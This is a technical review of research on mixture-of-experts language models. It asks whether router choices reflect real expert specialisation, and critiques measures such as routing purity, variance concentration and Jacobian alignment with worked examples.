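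A separate analysis of individual words gives a more plausible picture of the committee's role. Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. For the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with switching off random experts or equally busy ones. Removing the experts with the largest weights should disturb a layer's output whatever those experts do, so the test doesn't establish that the committee has a special role.

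### A test with known domains

Nobody knows the ideal division of ordinary text among experts. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, therefore built a data set with an obvious one: equal amounts of Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their standard model has a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four of which process each token, so every language can have four experts of its own. They measure specialisation by routing purity:

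$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{\max_d f_{e,d}}{f_e}$$

Here $f_e$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $f_{e,d}$ is the share that go to expert $e$ and come from language $d$. An expert that receives tokens from only one language contributes 1. With eight equally common languages, random routing would give about 1/8.

Falke and colleagues compared learned routing with a reference router that restricts tokens to the four experts for their language. Applying this rule to every token gave the worst results, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, applied the rule only to the half of the tokens it classified most confidently, and let the other half go to any expert. This version had a lower prediction error than any learned router they tested.

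They then trained 98 models with different balancing methods, strengths and scopes. The number of sequences over which they balanced the load mattered most, in agreement with Qiu and colleagues. The choice of method mattered little, but dropping the tokens that exceeded an expert's capacity prevented specialisation. A combined score for purity and even use of the experts had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction error, so models that scored well on both usually predicted better. When they trained the same 98 configurations on ordinary web data, the correlation was only −0.28.

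In a model 35 times larger, trained on ordinary data, balancing over 64 sequences instead of four lowered the prediction error even though the experts were used just as evenly. The gains were largest on specialised text such as mathematics. Falke and colleagues attribute this to better specialisation, although they could not compute purity there because it requires known domains.

These results are good evidence that division by domain can be useful. But the domains are languages with different scripts, so a router could reach high purity from token identity alone, without any sensitivity to topic.

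### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain topic routing by the router's linear form. The router gives a hidden state $x$ the scores $Wx$, where the rows of the matrix $W$ are the router's vectors. The scores of two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$ differ by $W(x-x')$, which has length at most $\|W\|\,\|x-x'\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. If two hidden states are close, their scores must therefore be close.

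In the toy layer, the four-expert router gave the token (1, 2) scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Moving the token to (1.1, 2) changes the scores to 2, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.9. The difference between the two score vectors has length 0.24, which is within the bound of 2.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and experts 1 and 2 still run.

Proposition 1 refines this bound. Hidden states in a real layer vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so only the router's response to those directions matters much. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection that keeps the $r$ strongest directions in the data:

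$$\|W(x-x')\|\;\le\;\|W\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(x-x')\|\;+\;\|W(I-\Pi_r)(x-x')\|$$

The last term collects the weak directions, and it is small if the data hardly extend along them.

Tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, but tokens with very different hidden states can also get the same scores. Mixtral's router has eight vectors with 4,096 entries each, so a hidden state can move in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing any score. For pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between scores. The points form a triangle because pairs with similar hidden states all have similar scores, while pairs with distant hidden states range from nearly identical scores to very different ones. They call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar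 expert use in their abstract, but the plot supports only sufficiency.

Similar hidden states guarantee similar router scores, but not the same choice of experts. In the toy layer, the token (1, 1.1) scores 1.1, 1, 0.9 and −0.1 and uses experts 1 and 2. The token (1.2, 1.1) scores 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 0.1 and uses experts 2 and 3. This small move replaces expert 1 with expert 3 because the first token's top three scores were almost tied. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same sensitivity in real models. When they kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of the tokens.

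The same relation holds for whole texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones, averaged the hidden states within each text, and compared the texts in pairs. Pairs with more similar averages used more similar sets of experts, and pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. This explains the domain differences without assuming anything about the experts. Mathematical text produces different hidden states from ordinary web text, so a linear router tends to select different experts for it.

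The router's dependence on the hidden state also explains why context matters more in deeper layers. The word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in gpt-oss-20b's first layer whether the context was everyday life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers. By then, attention has mixed information from the surrounding words into the hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think the context-independent routing in *OpenMoE* resulted from insufficient training.

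### Balancing and the direction that all tokens share

Hidden states in one layer often have a large component in common. Proposition 2 describes what a balancing loss does to this component. Each hidden state is $x_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. If $\mu$ alone gives four experts the scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the individual parts change any score by at most 0.5, then expert 1 scores highest for every token.

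For small scores, the softmax is nearly linear: each expert's probability is $1/E$ plus $1/E$ times the amount by which its score exceeds the mean score. Averaging over all tokens removes the individual parts. If the loss is the squared distance between the average probabilities and equal shares, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{E^2}\,\big\|W\mu-\overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\big\|^2$$

where $\overline{W\mu}$ is the mean of the scores that $\mu$ produces and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The loss is smallest when $\mu$ gives every expert the same score. The shared part then has no effect on the choice, and only the individual parts decide. The derivation covers a simplified loss acting alone, so in a real model, which also learns to predict text, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect only a partial effect.

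They compared gpt-oss-20b, whose developers balanced the load with an auxiliary loss, with Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced it without one. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike with depth, but from about the middle of the network the router's scores do not, and the router responds only weakly to the direction those states share. Trinity-Mini's router shows no such suppression. But the models also differ in optimiser (AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity-Mini), and Trinity-Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router may have had less to suppress. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, has the same architecture but again differs in both optimiser and balancing method. The comparison is consistent with the proposition, but it can't isolate the effect of the loss.

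### Where routing stops matching content

If routing follows hidden states, it should match topics only as well as the hidden states do. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this in three settings.

The first experiment used solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. The researchers traced which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routed tokens, then measured the overlap between sets using Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for the same model's solutions to different problems. It was much higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

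The result shows that changing the author alters routing about as much as changing the problem. The paper's abstract describes this as no more overlap for the same question than for entirely different ones, omitting that the solutions to different questions had the same author. Showing that the problem has no effect would require solutions that differ in both author and problem, but the comparison always holds one of the two fixed. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without a chance level. If all experts were used equally, 80% of the traffic would require 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. If half of the experts could handle that traffic, the chance overlap would be 33%.

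The second setting compared routing while a model reads a prompt with routing while it writes the answer. Ling-mini was given three pairs of queries that differed in concept, style or the language of the requested answer, and expert use in the prompt was nearly identical within each pair. As the answers grew, the similarity persisted for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and expert use in the prompt did not predict which would happen. Three pairs is a small sample, but the result adds to the doubts about the standing committee, because Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing at the end of the prompt.

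The third concerned the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this by running one hand-written paragraph through the model and pruning each of the last two layers to the 12 experts, out of 32, that the model used most. Prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose substantially when the text also included an answer, so the pruned experts mattered mainly during generation.

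Their explanation is that gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same tokens, so its last layers prepare nearly the same output at the end of any prompt. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without a reasoning phase, did not show a comparable collapse. Repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthens the shared direction, pushed other models towards similar behaviour. Late hidden states may therefore reflect the upcoming output more than the input. If so, labelling prompts by topic is the wrong way to look for specialisation in those layers.

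### How a router vector and its expert learn from the same tokens

So far the explanation involves only the router and its input. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, connect the router to what the experts learn. The score of expert $i$ is $w_i\cdot x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a number times $x$. An expert's first step is also a set of dot products with $x$, one for each row of its input matrices, so the gradient for each of those rows is another number times $x$:

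$$\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}=\gamma_i\,x,\qquad \nabla_{u_{i,m}}\mathcal{L}=\delta_{i,m}\,x$$

Here $u_{i,m}$ is the $m$-th row of an input matrix of expert $i$. After a token with hidden state (1, 2), plain gradient descent might add (0.1, 0.2) to the router vector and subtract (0.05, 0.1) from a row of the expert, both multiples of (1, 2). Over many tokens, the router vector and the expert's rows become differently weighted sums of the same hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

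The argument assumes that a token leaves the router vectors of unchosen experts unchanged, which is true if the softmax covers only the chosen experts. In OLMoE it covers all 64, so every router vector receives some gradient from every token. The argument also assumes that the optimiser preserves the direction of each update, but AdamW changes it by rescaling each entry separately. Ahrac and colleagues accept that under AdamW the shared history makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it.

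To test the prediction, they fed 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three models, chosen experts with higher router scores tended to have larger values in their first step. The difference between chosen and unchosen experts varied more by model. In OLMoE, the chosen experts responded more strongly through both of their input matrices, by 0.47 and 0.29 standard deviations, in every layer. Qwen3 showed a clear difference in only one matrix (0.17, against −0.01 in the other), and DeepSeek only in the other (0.28, against 0.01 in the first).

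Ahrac and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They left OLMoE's routing unchanged but removed the component along each chosen expert's router vector from that expert's input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights. Removing the router's direction was among the five most damaging of the 33 removals in 14 of the 16 layers, though in one layer it slightly improved prediction. So the experts generally use the information that led the router to select them.

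Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the learned router with running averages. Each expert kept an average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages had the highest cosine similarity to its hidden state, after a bias correction for load. This router had no trained weights, yet the training perplexity of a model with about a billion parameters rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, and load was the most even of the four versions they trained. Much of the loss in quality came from rare tokens and tokens between clusters. They conclude that tracking such averages is a substantial part of what routers learn, but it is hard to say how large a part without a run that used random routing.

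The auxiliary loss interferes with this process because it sends a gradient along $x$ to every router vector on every token. In two models that started from the same weights, the average cosine between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the auxiliary loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with bias-based balancing. Random vectors with 1,024 entries would have cosines within about 0.03 of zero. The model with the auxiliary loss also used a z-loss, so the auxiliary loss may not be the only cause of its higher cosines.

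Ahrac and colleagues argue that the loss "breaks" the coupling and leaves the softmax with less information to tell experts apart. The cosines alone don't show this. If every router vector contains the same component $c$, then $c\cdot x$ adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax. For example, if two perpendicular router vectors of length 1 both gain the same component of length 1.3, perpendicular to each, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.63, but every token still goes to the same expert as before. Measuring the damage would require subtracting the average router vector first.

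Proposition 2 allows this kind of common component, since it requires only that the experts respond equally to the shared direction. The two models had almost the same training perplexity, 15.09 with the auxiliary loss and 15.01 without. OLMoE, whose developers used an auxiliary loss and a z-loss, shows the clearest difference between chosen and unchosen experts. The auxiliary loss changes the router's geometry considerably, but the evidence that it destroys the coupling is weak.

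### Different experts or different hidden states

Proposition 1 holds for any linear router, including one with random weights. If code and prose have different hidden states, a random router will usually favour different experts for each, even if all the experts are identical. The even share $k/E$ is therefore too low a chance level for the routed-token ratio. A fairer chance level would be the ratio for random routers of the same size, applied to the same hidden states and corrected to the same load balance. A ratio above that level would show that training had made the router more sensitive to topic, but not that the experts compute different things.

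Coupling makes experts likely to diverge, because they start with different weights and learn from different tokens. But different tokens may need much the same processing, and an expert can respond strongly to its chosen tokens without producing a different output from other experts.

In these studies, prediction error is better evidence of specialisation than routing tables. The choice of expert affected predictions, which would not happen if all experts computed the same function. In the eight-language models, sending the recognisable tokens to experts for their own language gave better predictions than any learned routing. In gpt-oss-20b, the 12 remaining experts could not replace the other 20 once the text included an answer. Neither result shows how much the experts differ or in what way.

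Experts could still differ from one another when routing depends only weakly on topic. They could divide tokens by grammar, by position in the sentence or by the next word to be predicted, and each expert would then receive a similar share of the text on law, medicine and mathematics.

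## How concentrated each expert's inputs are

Researchers can look for expert specialisation without guessing whether it follows topic, grammar or position, by measuring how concentrated each expert's inputs are. If an expert receives a narrow kind of token, such as closing brackets, most of the variance in its input hidden states should lie along a few directions, whereas the inputs of an expert that receives every kind of token should vary along many. Liu measured this concentration in *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, and later applied a variant of the method to Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE.

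### From routing weights to effective rank

The method is a principal component analysis in which each token counts in proportion to its routing weight. For expert $e$, let $N_e$ be the sum of the weights $g_e(x_i)$ over all tokens. The weighted mean and covariance of the expert's inputs are

$$\mu_e=\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i} g_e(x_i)\,x_i,\qquad C_e=\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i} g_e(x_i)\,(x_i-\mu_e)(x_i-\mu_e)^{\top}$$

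The eigenvalues of $C_e$, in descending order $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, are the variances along the principal components. The first $k$ components account for a share

$$V_k=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

of the total, where $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which $V_k$ reaches 0.9. Variance concentration is $V_k$ at some small $k$, such as four or ten.

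The four tokens used earlier, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have variances of 9 and 1 when they count equally. If a soft router gives expert A a weight of 0.9 on the first two and 0.1 on the last two, and gives expert B the reverse, the two experts process the same tokens but their inputs have different effective ranks. A's variances are 16.2 and 0.2, so one component holds 99% of the total and the effective rank is one. B's are both 1.8, so it needs both components and the effective rank is two. Under top-k routing, most tokens have zero weight for a given expert and drop out of that expert's sums.

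Effective rank doesn't depend on how widely the hidden states spread, so shrinking all the differences between tokens tenfold leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't reflect the weakest directions, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that these can affect routing.

Concentration can be a misleading measure of how narrow an expert's inputs are, because an expert that receives two kinds of token can have much more concentrated inputs than an expert that receives one. Suppose one expert receives a single kind of token, whose hidden states vary equally along ten directions, with variance 1 in each. The first component then accounts for 10% of the variance. A second expert receives equal numbers of two such kinds, whose centres lie 6 apart. Its inputs have variance 10 along the line between the centres and 1 in each of the other nine directions, so the first component accounts for 10/19 of the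 variance, or 53%.

### A reversal between synthetic data and text

Liu first tried the method on a layer with eight experts and hidden states of 64 entries. The 512 inputs came from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, in which every entry varies independently and by the same amount. The targets came independently from the same distribution, so the networks could only memorise random pairs. For comparison, Liu trained a dense model, in which a single feed-forward network processes every input. The dense model needed about three components to account for 90% of the variance, whereas the experts typically needed more than 20.

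Liu then trained three-layer transformers on part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the first mixture-of-experts layer. The dense model needed about 20 components and the experts about three. The table compares these results with the values expected from an analysis of the raw Gaussian inputs, calculated using the Marchenko–Pastur law for the eigenvalues of random samples.

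| Components for 90% of variance | Reported, Gaussian data | Expected for raw Gaussian inputs | Reported, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | about 3 | about 53 | about 20 |
| Experts, top-2 routing | more than 20 | about 43 | 3.1 |
| Experts, soft routing | more than with top-2 | at most about 53 | 3.0 |

The dense figure of three components cannot describe the inputs. In an isotropic 64-dimensional Gaussian, each component holds 1/64 of the variance, so reaching 90% takes 58 components. A sample of 512 lowers this only to about 53, because some directions vary more than others by chance. Liu's description of the method mentions only the hidden states that enter the layer. Either the dense figure comes from other vectors, such as the network's internal activations, or the calculation contains an error.

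The experts' figure is also a poor measure of specialisation. The router chooses experts using only eight scores, so for Gaussian inputs its choice cannot affect the variance in the 56 directions perpendicular to all eight router vectors. Even if routing removed all variance along the other eight directions, reaching 90% of the remaining variance would take 51 components with unlimited data. The expected value for top-2 routing is lower, at 43, because an average expert receives only 128 of the 512 inputs.

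Sample size may also explain why, on the synthetic data, the first ten components held more of the variance under top-2 routing than under soft routing. Liu concludes from this difference that sharper routing gives each expert a narrower range of inputs. But for raw Gaussian inputs, the first ten components should hold about 35% of the variance in a random set of 128 and about 25% in the full set of 512. Random routing would therefore produce a difference in the same direction.

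### Testing the explanation for the reversal

Liu attributes the reversal to the structure of language. Gaussian inputs spread evenly in every direction, while the hidden states of text occupy a curved region with few dimensions. According to Liu, a dense layer has to handle all contexts with one transformation, which raises its effective rank, while routing splits the tokens into simpler groups.

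This could explain why the experts' effective rank falls from more than 20 on Gaussian data to three on text, but not why the dense model's rises from three to 20. Structured inputs should need fewer components than isotropic ones in a dense model too. If the correct dense value on Gaussian data is about 53, there is no reversal, because both kinds of model need fewer components on text and the dense model needs more than the experts in both settings.

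The comparison of routing methods also counts against the explanation that splitting the tokens into groups causes the low rank. If it did, top-2 routing should lower the rank more than soft routing, which sends every token to every expert. On WikiText, the rank was 3.1 ± 0.3 with top-2 routing and 3.0 ± 0.2 with soft routing. Liu suggests that balanced load, rather than sparse routing, determines how compressed each expert's inputs are, but did not vary the balance to test this.

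The covariance of all tokens in the layer provides another check. Since the routing weights on each token sum to one, the overall covariance $C$ splits exactly into variation within experts and variation between their means:

$$C=\sum_{e}\frac{N_e}{N}\Big[C_e+(\mu_e-\mu)(\mu_e-\mu)^{\top}\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $\mu$ is their overall mean. Eight experts, each with its own three main directions, could together account for an effective rank of 20. But if all eight shared the same three, differences between the experts' means would add at most seven more directions. Together these directions would hold at least 90% of the total variance, so the effective rank of all tokens together would be at most ten.

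Soft routing is probably closer to the second case. Liu later found that the experts' main subspaces nearly coincided under soft routing in a similar small transformer. If the same is true here, the tokens in the soft-routing model needed at most about ten components even before they were divided among experts. Much of the gap between 20 and three would then come from comparing two separately trained models. An ordinary principal component analysis of all the tokens entering the mixture-of-experts layer would settle the question.

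### Concentration in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE

*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) compared large pretrained models, pairing Mixtral with the dense Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-MoE with the dense Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two collections of text with more than 16,000 tokens each. In the layers shown, the first four components held about 50% of the variance for the experts and less than 20% for the dense models. The experts reached about 80% within 20 components, while the dense layers needed many more. Liu concludes that routing concentrates tokens into lower-dimensional subspaces.

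But Liu had changed the method, multiplying each hidden state by its routing weight and running an ordinary principal component analysis on all the tokens instead of using the weighted covariance. A token that never reaches the expert has a weight of zero, so it stays in the data as a vector of zeros, whereas the weighted covariance would have left it out.

The effect of these zeros is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $p$ of the tokens reaches the expert, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and all of them have the same routing weight. The weight then only changes the scale, so we can set it to 1. Let $z$ be the hidden state for a token that reaches the expert and zero for any other token. The average of $z$ is $p\mu$, and the average of $zz^{\top}$ is $p(C+\mu\mu^{\top})$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the covariance:

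$$\mathrm{Cov}(z)=p\,(C+\mu\mu^{\top})-p^2\mu\mu^{\top}=p\,C+p(1-p)\,\mu\mu^{\top}$$

The first term is the covariance we want, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the shares. The second is spurious variance between the expert's tokens and the zeros, and it lies entirely in the direction of the mean.

Suppose that $C$ is the identity matrix in ten dimensions, the mean has squared length 10, and $p=1/4$, as for an average expert in Mixtral. Each direction's true share of the variance is 10%. After zero-padding, the direction of the mean has variance 0.25 + 1.875 = 2.125 and the other nine have 0.25 each. The first component then holds 2.125/4.375, or 49%, even if the router picks tokens at random. For Qwen1.5-MoE, where $p=4/60$, the same calculation gives 53%. A dense layer has $p=1$, so the spurious term vanishes and the first component stays at 10%. Zero-padding therefore makes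 experts look more concentrated than dense layers even when their inputs have the same covariance.

Unequal routing weights make the distortion slightly worse. With equal weights in Mixtral, the spurious term is $0.75\,\mu\mu^{\top}$ when the coefficient of $C$ is scaled to 1. If half of an expert's tokens have a weight of 0.73 and half have 0.27, regardless of their hidden states, this term rises to $0.79\,\mu\mu^{\top}$.

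### How much of the result the zeros could explain

The size of the distortion depends on the mean of the expert's inputs. Suppose the inputs are no more concentrated than a dense layer's, with 15% of their variance in the first three components, and the mean points in a direction with little variance. Zero-padding would then raise the share of the first four components to 50% if the mean's squared length were about 0.93 times the inputs' total variance in Mixtral, or 0.75 times in Qwen1.5-MoE.

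Means of roughly this size occur in practice. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), which studied a language model without experts, found a mean state of length 107 among states with an average length of 132. The squared length of this mean is about 1.9 times the total variance. The paper also gives the ratio of the lengths as 58%, which doesn't match these figures and would imply a multiple of about 0.5 instead. Capturing 90% of the variance around the mean took 1,131 of 2,496 components, so inputs can have a large mean and still vary in many directions. A substantial mean is also plausible in mixture-of-experts models, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe a large shared component in gpt-oss-20b.

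The zeros explain Liu's other figure, 80% of the variance in 20 components, less well because they add variance in only one direction. With the means just calculated, 20 components would reach 80% after padding only if the expert's 19 strongest components held about two-thirds of its variance without the zeros. Dense layers need many more than 20 components to reach 80%, so some concentration may remain after correction. That concentration could come from real specialisation or from the other differences between the expert and dense measurements. The 90% effective rank is less sensitive to the zeros, at least when the mean is moderate, and stays at nine in the ten-dimensional example.

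*Soft Clustering* gives the correct weighted covariance, but it also defines the weighted samples as $\sqrt{g_e}$ times the hidden state, and an ordinary analysis of those samples would have the same flaw. The flaw would matter little for Gaussian inputs, whose mean is near zero, and more for text, so it could have contributed to the low ranks of the top-2 experts on WikiText. It would not easily explain equally low ranks under soft routing, which produces no zeros.

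### Controls for sample size, model and outliers

A sound comparison needs a random set of tokens as large as the set that the expert receives. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied a related measure, the participation ratio:

$$\gamma=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $\gamma$ equals $D$. They show that small samples bias the estimate downwards. When the analysis includes every entry of the hidden states, and under some simplifying assumptions, the measured value follows

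$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where $P$ is the number of tokens. An average expert in Qwen1.5-MoE receives about 1,070 of 16,000 tokens. If the true value is 500, the full set gives about 485 and the expert's share about 341, even if the router assigned the tokens at random.

Chun and colleagues confirmed this estimation bias with the Llama 3 language model, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, but their corrected estimate stayed close to its value for the full set. Their estimator also accepts a weight for each token, so researchers could apply it to soft routing.

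A simpler control is to shuffle an expert's routing weights randomly among the tokens many times, rerun the analysis each time, and compare the real value with the resulting range. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the unevenness of the weights, so it would also have exposed the flaw in *Geometric Asymmetry*. In the ten-dimensional example, where the router picks tokens at random, the shuffled weights would also give about 49%.

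An expert's inputs and the baseline they are compared with should come from the same model's hidden states. The natural baseline for Mixtral's experts is all the tokens that enter the same Mixtral layer, rather than the inputs to a layer of Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an even less suitable baseline for Qwen1.5-MoE, because it comes from a later generation. Training choices unrelated to routing can change the geometry considerably. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared two models with the same architecture, trained with different optimisers, and found hidden states with lengths of 25 to 35 in one and 12 to 14 in the other.

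Outlier tokens are a third problem. Transformers often develop extremely large values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, usually including the first token of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. If its squared length is $M$ and the squared lengths of all the other tokens add up to $R$, the strongest direction holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. For 511 tokens of length 1 and one of length 100, this lower bound is 95%, and subtracting the mean hardly changes it. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first token's representation from growing in LLaMA3 8B, the extreme concentration disappeared.

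Removing the first token isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten dense models. Removing the first token reduced that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An analysis therefore has to identify outliers by size rather than position.

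Mixtral has massive activations too. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced them to a single expert in layer 1, whose largest output value was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert. The huge values persist through nearly all later layers. Mixtral normalises each hidden state before passing it to the experts, which largely removes differences in length, so an analysis can give very different results before and after this step. Normalisation may not remove their effect completely, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick still saw the first token stand out among the inputs to several routers.

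Liu's four components hold only 50% of the variance in Mixtral, so no single direction can hold more than 90%. Outliers large enough to cause that did not dominate the result, though smaller ones could still have raised the figure. Smaller outliers could also create false differences between experts, because in Mixtral an outlier would make the two experts that receive it look narrow and leave the other six unaffected.

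### The "geometric elbow"

Liu also proposes using variance concentration to choose the number of experts. In cluster analysis, people often plot the spread within clusters against the number of clusters and look for an elbow, the point after which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. Liu hypothesises that a similar bend in variance concentration would mark the point of diminishing returns for experts. Neither of Liu's papers tests this. The small models all had eight experts, and Mixtral, with eight, and Qwen1.5-MoE, with 60, differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the number of experts.

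Sample size would also distort the curve. With top-2 routing and 16,000 tokens, an average expert receives 4,000 tokens if there are eight experts and 500 if there are 64. If the true participation ratio is 500 in both cases, the measured value falls from about 444 to 250. Even with random routing, the inputs would therefore look more concentrated as the number of experts grew. A correctly measured bend in the curve would still describe only the inputs. More experts could improve predictions if they computed different functions on similar inputs.

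*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews studies that directly measure how the number of experts affects performance. Zoph and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of sparse models declined sharply beyond 256 experts. Later work found that adding experts helps a lot on tasks that depend on memorised knowledge, while gains on complex reasoning tend to level off. The best number of experts may therefore depend on the task, which a single elbow in the geometry couldn't reflect.

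The best number of experts to select from a larger pool may also depend on the amount of training data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives this number by balancing three sources of error. Selecting more experts can reduce the error in approximating the target function, but it increases estimation error, because the model has more to estimate from its data, and routing error, because it has more possible routing choices to learn. Estimation and routing errors shrink as the training set grows, so the optimum rises with the amount of data.

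Liu's proposal could be tested directly by training models that differ only in their number of experts, say 8, 16, 32 and 64, then measuring concentration on equal numbers of tokens per expert and checking whether any bend coincides with the point where prediction error stops falling.

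## Whether experts respond to inputs in the same way

Two experts can receive different inputs and still apply the same function to them. Liu tests for this by measuring Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between two experts' average Jacobians. The values in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE are close to zero, so Liu concludes that their experts apply distinct transformations instead of variants of one function.

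### From two experts to one number

The calculation starts with $N$ hidden states $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that enter the layer. For each expert $e$, it finds the Jacobian $J_e(x_i)$ at every hidden state, averages these matrices and flattens the average into a long vector. It then takes the cosine between two experts' vectors:

$$\bar J_e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_e(x_i),\qquad v_e=\mathrm{vec}(\bar J_e),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(e,e')=\frac{v_e\cdot v_{e'}}{\|v_e\|\,\|v_{e'}\|}$$

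Two identical experts have an alignment of 1, and so do an expert and a copy whose outputs are doubled. Every expert processes the same hidden states, so any difference between the averages must come from the experts themselves. This is why the measure is aimed at functional specialisation.

This reasoning fails if the average uses the router's weights. Liu gives the plain average in the main description of the method, but writes in the appendix on the small transformers that the routing weights also entered the Jacobian averages. Each expert's Jacobian is then averaged over its own mix of tokens, so even identical experts can look different. For example, two copies of the function $(x_1^2,\;x_1x_2)$ have an alignment of −1 if one receives only the token (1, 2) and the other only (−1, −2), because the Jacobians at these two points are negatives of each other.

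### Differences and similarities that cancel

Even a plain average can make experts look more or less similar than they are. The table shows the flattened Jacobians of four small experts at two hidden states. Each expert has two inputs and two outputs.

| Expert | Function | Jacobian at (1, −1) | Jacobian at (−1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(x_1+x_1^2,\;x_2+x_2^2)$ | (3, 0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
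| B | $(x_1-x_1^2,\;x_2-x_2^2)$ | (−1, 0, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| C | $(5x_1^2,\;x_2)$ | (10, 0, 0, 1) | (−10, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| D | $(5x_1^2,\;x_1)$ | (10, 0, 1, 0) | (−10, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

A and B respond quite differently at each hidden state, where their Jacobians have a cosine of −0.6, but their alignment is 1 because their average Jacobians are identical. C and D respond almost identically at each hidden state, with a cosine of 0.99, but their alignment is 0. The large term they share changes sign between the two inputs, so it cancels in the average and leaves only the small terms in which they differ.

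The squares in this example have a counterpart in real models. Experts in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE multiply two projections of the same input, so part of their response is quadratic, and the derivative of that part changes sign with the input. How much of this derivative cancels across inputs depends on how the hidden states are distributed.

Alignment also misses differences that don't affect the Jacobian. For example, adding a fixed vector to an expert's output changes the output for every token but not the Jacobian. A Jacobian also describes only small changes around a given token, so two experts can have similar Jacobians at the sampled tokens but behave differently on inputs further from those tokens.

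The router's own response to the input is missing too. Differentiating the whole layer gives two sums:

$$J_{\text{layer}}(x)=\sum_e g_e(x)\,J_e(x)+\sum_e f_e(x)\,\nabla g_e(x)^{\top}$$

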